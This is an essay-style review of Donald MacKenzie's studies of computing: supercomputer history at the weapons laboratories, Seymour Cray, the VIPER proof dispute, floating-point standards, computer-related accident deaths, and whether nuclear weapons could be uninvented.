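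Livermore also influenced how people measured computer speed. Francis McMahon, a programmer there, collected short samples of typical code and found that a new computer's speed on them predicted its speed on full weapons programs. These samples became the Livermore Loops, a benchmark that spread through the industry. They included the fragment used to test the STAR-100.

Manufacturers usually quoted the arithmetic mean of the results, which overstates the overall speed of a machine that is very fast on a few samples. If a computer runs one sample at 100 million operations a second and another at 10 million, the arithmetic mean is 55 million. But if it does equal amounts of both kinds of work, its average speed is only about 18 million, the harmonic mean. McMahon wanted manufacturers to report the range between the two means.

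The laboratories' effects on computer architecture were mostly small. Stretch had a special mode for detecting rounding errors because Los Alamos asked for it. Livermore persuaded Control Data to change how its 6600 computer handled zeros, and Livermore staff believe that their Monte Carlo work led to special instructions in a later machine for gathering scattered data into vectors. In the 1980s Los Alamos asked for hardware to help find programming errors but did not get it. A customer's needs could have a larger effect on a design. Texas Instruments designed a vector computer around the calculations used in oil exploration and built the typical pattern of loops in those calculations into its instructions.

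Vector processing is the exception, and MacKenzie may make too little of it. The STAR-100 was built because Livermore asked for it, and vector machines dominated supercomputing for the next two decades. The laboratories disliked the STAR-100 and later refused its descendants, including the ETA10, whose designer had planned for a tenfold gain in speed. Livermore's request could still have had a lasting influence. But the Texas Instruments machine appeared at almost the same time, so vector processing might well have arrived without Livermore.

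In its own account, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) claims more credit, mostly for software. It lists early work on time-sharing, compilers and ways to restart an interrupted program, and says such work affected what manufacturers sold. This is compatible with MacKenzie's finding about architecture, but his question leaves out some of what the laboratories contributed.

### The charisma of Seymour Cray

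MacKenzie points to Seymour Cray to explain why the laboratories had so little lasting effect on architecture. Cray designed the Control Data 6600 and 7600 and then the Cray-1, and the laboratories bought them. He took suggestions from Fernbach and visited Livermore to ask how often its programs branched. But he also listened to the National Security Agency, and he built machines that handled many kinds of program well instead of excelling at one.

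In chapter 6, MacKenzie and Elzen ask how one engineer, Seymour Cray, gained so much authority. They use the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the extraordinary quality that followers see in a prophet or a warlord. Sociologists look for charisma in the followers' beliefs, not in the leader's personality. This approach suited the evidence, because Cray almost never gave interviews. MacKenzie and Elzen had videotapes of his talks, other people's recollections and anecdotes, many of them probably untrue.

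Cray had already made his name with an earlier Control Data computer, the 1604, but MacKenzie and Elzen trace his legend and his distinctive style to the work that produced the 6600. In 1961–62, perhaps by threatening to leave, he got Control Data to build him a laboratory in the woods near his home in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, a hundred miles from headquarters. Even the company's chairman needed his permission to visit. Cray's small team could concentrate on speed there, away from the demands of salespeople and other departments. They gave the 6600 only 64 instructions, less than a tenth of Stretch's number. Control Data received more than 100 orders for it, and IBM's chairman asked his staff how 34 people, "including the night janitor", had outdone them.

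MacKenzie and Elzen argue that Cray, the supposed lone genius in the woods, depended on a large network of people and organizations. A new transistor from Fairchild Semiconductor rescued the 6600 when the design was failing. Livermore committed itself to the machine long before it worked, which helped protect the project inside Control Data. James Thornton did much of the detailed design, and Les Davis, Cray's chief engineer, turned Cray's ideas into working products. Later, workers, mostly women, spent months wiring each Cray-1. Cray's daughter used to leave algebra questions on his desk in the evening and find the answers there in the morning, "like the elves had come". Outsiders did not see the other people's work either, and credited it to Cray.

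Weber thought that charisma could not last, and that a movement needs rules and officials to survive its founder. He called this change routinization. Cray left Control Data in 1972, when it decided to spend less on developing faster machines, and founded Cray Research. He planned to sell one model at a time to about 50 customers, most of whom he already knew. Los Alamos borrowed the first Cray-1 free for six months in 1976. But the next customer, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, refused to buy one unless the company also supplied the basic software.

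Cray Research set up a software group in Minneapolis, well away from Chippewa Falls. In the 1980s the company came to spend as much on software as on hardware, and by 1985 it had converted 200 major application packages to run on its machines. Customers who relied on this software did not want to start again, but Seymour Cray liked to begin every design with "a clean sheet of paper".

The company therefore had two lines of machines. The X-MP, designed by a team under Steve Chen, could use much of the Cray-1's software and sold almost 160 by the end of 1989, while Cray's own Cray-2 sold 24. When Cray Research could no longer afford to develop successors to both, it kept the X-MP's, which would suit about 200 existing installations, and moved the Cray-3 into a separate company under Cray.

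When a local newspaper reported that the Cray-3 team was moving to Colorado, 3,500 people wrote to ask for jobs before the company had advertised any. But the company never found a customer for the machine and filed for bankruptcy protection in March 1995. This fits the argument, since Cray still had his reputation but no longer had the network. It is not a clean test, though, because MacKenzie and Elzen's addendum also lists other causes: the end of the Cold War, manufacturing problems and competition from massively parallel computers, which combine hundreds or thousands of cheap processors.

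### Parallel machines after the end of testing

The two essays contain some evidence about the military uses of computers, which Martin considers far more important than the military's influence on their design. Stretch helped designers revise weapons and test them again during the last American atmospheric tests, in 1962. In 1966 the United States blocked the export of a 6600 meant for the French bomb program, but the French secretly did the calculations on another 6600 that was supposed to be for civilian work. But MacKenzie did not set out to study such uses. Later events strengthen Martin's case, because a change in what the laboratories used computers for soon changed the computers themselves.

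MacKenzie ended chapter 5 by speculating that, with the Cold War over, weapons design would become less important, and so the old programs would constrain the laboratories less. The laboratories could then explore massively parallel machines, perhaps as part of a new role.

The first few years went roughly as he expected. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. McCoy, Clouse and Neely write in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995* that Livermore's computing center shrank from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992. One official, arguing for more money, showed managers a slide that put the laboratory's computing power slightly below Finland's.

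But the government decided to keep its old warheads much longer than planned without testing them, and the weapons programs became more important than ever. A 1995 initiative aimed to simulate a complete weapon in three dimensions within a decade, on a computer doing 100 trillion floating-point operations a second. Livermore reached that goal in 2005, but routine use at a resolution good enough for weapons work took much longer. McCoy and colleagues, who all held senior posts in the program, date its first demonstration to about 2019.

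Charles McMillan, then director of Los Alamos, said in a statement quoted by The Next Platform that aging weapons tend to develop three-dimensional features, which only very accurate models can capture. For the largest problems, designers gave up overnight runs. LLNL's *50 Years of Computation* (2002) describes a simulation of the first stage of a hydrogen bomb that used 1,000 processors for 492 hours, or nearly three weeks.

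MacKenzie was right that the laboratories would turn to massively parallel machines, but largely wrong about the reason. He expected the change to come because weapons programs would matter less, but it happened on a large scale because simulation had to replace nuclear testing. Cheap microprocessors also played a part, as he had foreseen, and Livermore had started a three-year trial of parallel computing in October 1989, before testing stopped. The old programs were less of an obstacle than his interviewees had suggested. The laboratories moved to the new architecture without any nuclear tests and used other experiments to check their models.

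Livermore's current machine, El Capitan, has 44,544 processors (Lockwood, *El Capitan*), compared with the 1,024 planned for SOLOMON. The laboratory still designs weapons, and LLNL (2024) says scientists will use El Capitan to maintain the aging stockpile and to develop two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93.

Floating-point speed is still the usual measure of a supercomputer, so that part of MacKenzie's finding still holds. El Capitan came second in the November 2026 ranking of the world's fastest machines, behind China's LineShine, which performed 2.198 quintillion operations a second. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) also reports that LineShine came first on another benchmark with only 22 quadrillion operations a second, 1 percent of that speed, so McMahon's warning about relying on a single flattering number still applies.

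MacKenzie's view that the market had come to shape supercomputing also looks sound. The NNSA (2026), which now oversees the laboratories, has announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two new computers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, on a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The agency calls this "codesign", so the laboratory presumably has some say in the details. But the biggest buyers are now elsewhere. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reports that new hardware is going to AI data centers, while traditional supercomputers have become a lower priority.

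## Proof, fatal accidents and bomb design: how machines are known

A benchmark measures a computer's speed, but not whether it will always do what its designers intended. Testing can't show that either, because even a simple chip has too many combinations of inputs and internal states to try them all. In the 1980s some computer scientists turned to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or chip design matches a written specification. In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that such proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

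### The VIPER dispute

VIPER was the first chip on the market whose makers claimed to have such a proof. John Cullyer and two colleagues designed it at a Ministry of Defence laboratory and described it at four levels:

- **A:** the specification, which lays down what each instruction should change
- **B:** the steps the chip goes through to carry out an instruction
- **C:** the chip's main components and what each should do
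- **D:** the individual logic gates, in enough detail to control the manufacturing equipment

If each level correctly implements the one above it, the gates must match the specification. Cullyer proved the link between A and B on paper in three weeks. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, then proved it again on a computer, which made every step of the reasoning explicit. This took six months and more than a million inferences. She next tried to prove that level C matched the specification, but by May 1988, after more than seven million steps, she had decided that finishing would take too much work.

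Cohn also worried about how companies and journalists were describing VIPER, since even a complete proof would leave two possible sources of error. The specification might not express what the designers wanted, and the physical chip might not match the description of its gates. A proof can't rule out either error, because it only relates one formal description to another. VIPER's designers knew this, and had two companies make the chip by different processes so that the versions could be compared.

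NASA commissioned a review from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of a Texas company that was developing its own verified chip. They accepted only the link between A and B as formally proved. The designers had connected C and D by simulation and by checking cases, and Brock and Hunt said nobody had proved that the checks covered every case. Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of their draft.

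By then Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had bought rights to sell VIPER tools. Sales were poor, partly because the chip was too simple and slow for many uses. Nobody had found a fault in the chip, but in January 1991 Charter took the ministry to court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard.

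The dispute was about what "proof" means. For a strict formalist, a proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a mechanical rule. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, replied that by this standard "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable", since mathematicians usually publish shorter arguments that persuade other mathematicians. Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, had used the same fact in 1979 to attack program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and reusing its proof, and that nobody will do this with an unreadable verification.

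In 1987 MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. He says the VIPER case came close to confirming this, which slightly overstates it, because a judge could have asked what the ministry had led Charter to believe without ruling on the nature of proof. No court appears to have ruled on it since. MacKenzie also expected that once people agreed to use formal proofs, they would go to court over the rules of logic used in them. One rule he thought they might dispute was that either a statement or its negation must be true, which some mathematicians reject for infinite sets. There is little sign of such lawsuits so far.

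In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), MacKenzie placed VIPER in a longer history of computer proof and found that standards of proof differed between communities. As of 2026, mathematicians widely accept machine-checked proofs, and some major new results come with them. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, which is the first of Cohn's gaps.

### Arithmetic by committee

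Even arithmetic gives a sociologist something to study. Everybody agrees on how to add, but a computer stores a limited number of digits, so its designers must decide how to round and what to do with numbers too large or too small to store. Manufacturers made different decisions. In chapter 8 MacKenzie cites a compound-interest problem to which four types of calculator gave four answers, ranging from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18.

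In 1977 a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began work on a standard for floating-point arithmetic. Its members argued most about how to handle very small numbers. The smallest number that the proposed format could store in the normal way was about 10⁻³⁸. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose computers were popular with scientists, replaced any smaller result with zero. William Kahan of Berkeley, who advised the chipmaker Intel, wanted to keep some of these smaller results, with fewer digits of accuracy.

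Suppose a computer subtracts *m* from 1.5*m* and then adds *m* back. DEC's scheme turns the intermediate result, 0.5*m*, into zero, so the final answer is *m*. Kahan's scheme gives the correct answer, 1.5*m*. But Kahan's scheme was more complicated to build, and its missing digits could cause large errors later in a calculation.

Neither scheme was better in every respect. The committee voted for Kahan's in 1980, and it became the standard in 1985. MacKenzie mentions that Kahan had a forceful personality and that all but one of the meetings were in the San Francisco Bay area, close to Intel and far from DEC's base in Massachusetts. Technical argument counted too, since an expert DEC had hired to study the question gave Kahan's scheme qualified support. MacKenzie calls his evidence that commercial interests swayed people's judgment "tentative". Increasing returns to adoption then helped the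 standard spread, because programmers wrote software for it.

Both sides used ordinary arithmetic to identify wrong answers, but disagreed about which errors were worth the trouble of avoiding. Laithwaite's conclusion in Times Higher Education, that "even arithmetic can be open to opinion", therefore goes too far.

### Counting the dead

A rounding error helped cause the deaths of the 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, on February 25, 1991. The Patriot system's clock counted tenths of a second, and its software multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the stored value, and every time calculated from it, was about 0.0001 percent too small. An upgrade introduced a more accurate conversion, but the programmers left it out in one place. The software then compared times converted in two different ways, and the discrepancy grew for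 as long as the system ran. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, enough for the radar to look in the wrong place for a missile as fast as a Scud.

The Army had already found the problem and warned users about "very long run times", but officials assumed that nobody would run a Patriot for long enough to matter. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran a day late.

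In chapter 9, MacKenzie tries to count all such deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992. His main source was *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann collected reports of computer failures, mostly from the English-language press. MacKenzie looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each case. He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, and included a death if the computer was an important cause, even if it had not broken down. He left out people killed by military computers that worked as intended.

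MacKenzie found 1,075 deaths, plus an uncertain number among cancer patients at a hospital in North Staffordshire. For nine years, staff there had corrected radiation doses by hand without realizing that the software already did this, so about 1,000 patients received too little radiation. An inquiry concluded only that the resulting deaths were probably in the tens.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share of the 1,075 |
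|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus the "tens" | 92% |
| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software errors | 30 | 3% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% |

MacKenzie gives the total as 1,100 ± 1,000. A stricter definition could cut the figure to about 100, while unreported accidents could nearly double it. He calls his numerical conclusions "dubious" and hopes mainly to persuade public agencies to collect better data. He had no figures for how much people used each kind of system, so he could not calculate how risky any of them was.

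The shares need similar caution. Three air disasters, in 1979, 1983 and 1988, killed 816 people, about three-quarters of the total. Without them, interaction would account for about 66 percent of the deaths instead of 92. Interaction would still be the largest cause, but its exact share means little. The categories also overlap. Dhahran is one of only two cases classed as software error, although the Army's assumptions and the late delivery also contributed.

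In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but the crew, under great stress, believed it was descending toward them. The crew of the *Sides*, a less computerized ship nearby, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. The political scientist Gene Rochlin argued that the crews of highly automated ships lose some understanding because they no longer have to piece the information together themselves.

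Confidence in a machine can have a similar effect. A pilot whose navigation system has worked perfectly for thousands of hours may stop checking it against other information and so miss a rare mistake. MacKenzie thinks that computers had killed relatively few people because engineers distrusted them and added backups and mechanical safeguards. He therefore wants engineers to make computers safer while everybody still believes they are dangerous. His explanation is plausible, but his count of deaths can't test it, because he had no measure of how much anyone trusted the machines.

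Laithwaite objected to including Dhahran because, he argued, the real cause of death was that people had ordered the missile to be fired. But a death can have several causes, and the soldiers were relying on a defense that failed. MacKenzie concedes that a critic might not call these deaths accidental. Laithwaite's stronger complaint is that MacKenzie's conclusion, that computers had not been a major cause of death, was too obvious to need saying. MacKenzie drew it by comparing his total with the 4,274 people who died on British roads in 1992 alone.

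Martin thought the study's scope was too narrow because it leaves out people who died making computers and people killed by computerized weapons. MacKenzie says he excluded civilian bystanders "reluctantly", partly because reliable figures were hard to get. That is a fair reason for a study of accidents, but it means his total can't be used to measure the harm computers have done.

### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

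In Chapter 10, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenge the assumption that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argue that designing and making the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as the public physics and surviving documents. People pass on this tacit knowledge by working together, and if nobody used it for perhaps two generations, it might disappear. People could still build the weapons again, but they would have to reinvent much of the work.

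Some of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which was first planned for 38 scientists and assistants. The physicists thought little would remain to be done once others had supplied the nuclear material. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because it had taken on extra tasks, but also because many practical problems had proved much harder than the physicists expected.

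MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers. One had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Many designers opposed a ban on testing, so they had an interest in saying such things. But those who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have wanted to claim that programs were enough.

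The record of other countries is harder to interpret:

| Program | Began | First test | Help with design from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed documents from Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Very little, from Soviet advisers |

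Every later nuclear weapons program took longer than the first, even when it had a description of a working bomb. The Soviet and British teams each set out to copy an American weapon but had to repeat much of the original work. Iraq bought advanced equipment and software abroad but had still not built a bomb by 1991, partly because it was short of skilled people.

However, most of these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so the dates don't show how long the design alone took. Britain had Los Alamos veterans but took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. This fits poorly with a theory that stresses personal contact, although Britain also had fewer resources and gave the work a lower priority. The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their argument.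 Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs took less time than it did, so tacit knowledge may matter less at that stage.

They also concede that everyone would still know the weapons are possible, which the first designers did not, and that some of the skills exist in civilian industry and other military work. They could not rule out that a crude weapon would need much less skill. They therefore compare tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a country trying to rearm and give others time to notice. Lasting disarmament would also require that nuclear materials be controlled and that governments no longer want the weapons.

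MacKenzie and Spinardi recommend actor-network theory for studying how governments might change their minds. Martin found this strange, since peace researchers and activists, some of them experts on nuclear weapons, had worked on that question for decades. He is right that MacKenzie and Spinardi overlooked this work. Their argument about skills doesn't depend on it, but their proposals for disarmament do, because lost skills are little protection against a government determined to recover them.

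In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) takes a broader view, treating the weapons, together with the institutions and ideas that support them, as one large system that a country would have to unmake. Unmaking it would involve the loss of tacit knowledge, new forms of governance and a change in what the weapons mean to people.

The American program has since suffered a small loss of this kind. In the 2000s it needed a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records had survived and almost all the experienced staff had left. The program learned to make the material again, after delays and at extra cost. So a skill can disappear in about twenty years, but a rich country that still has its laboratories can recover it.

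MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a test ban could cause an accidental uninvention, as designers with experience of testing retired and their successors relied on computer models. The pause in testing that began in 1958 was a precedent. Designers came to trust their programs more during those three years, and a later test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of aging on the weapons. At a meeting at Los Alamos in 1993, one participant feared that too many people would be willing to certify weapons on "very little data, or maybe no data".

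The United States has not resumed nuclear testing, although in 2025 President Donald Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, discussed whether he meant nuclear explosions or the missiles that carry the warheads, and found that officials' later statements did not clear this up. In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry called his order to prepare for nuclear tests a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. Later that month, NNSA (2026) announced a chemical explosion in Nevada, intended to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the explosion to allegations that China is testing in secret.

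Experts quoted by Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that designers learn things from tests that they can't learn from documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi also doubted that the major powers would soon order new types of weapon, but the United States is now developing two. Its designers evidently believe they can manage without new tests. It is hard to know whether their judgment is as good as that of the people who trained them, because testing was the main way to find out.
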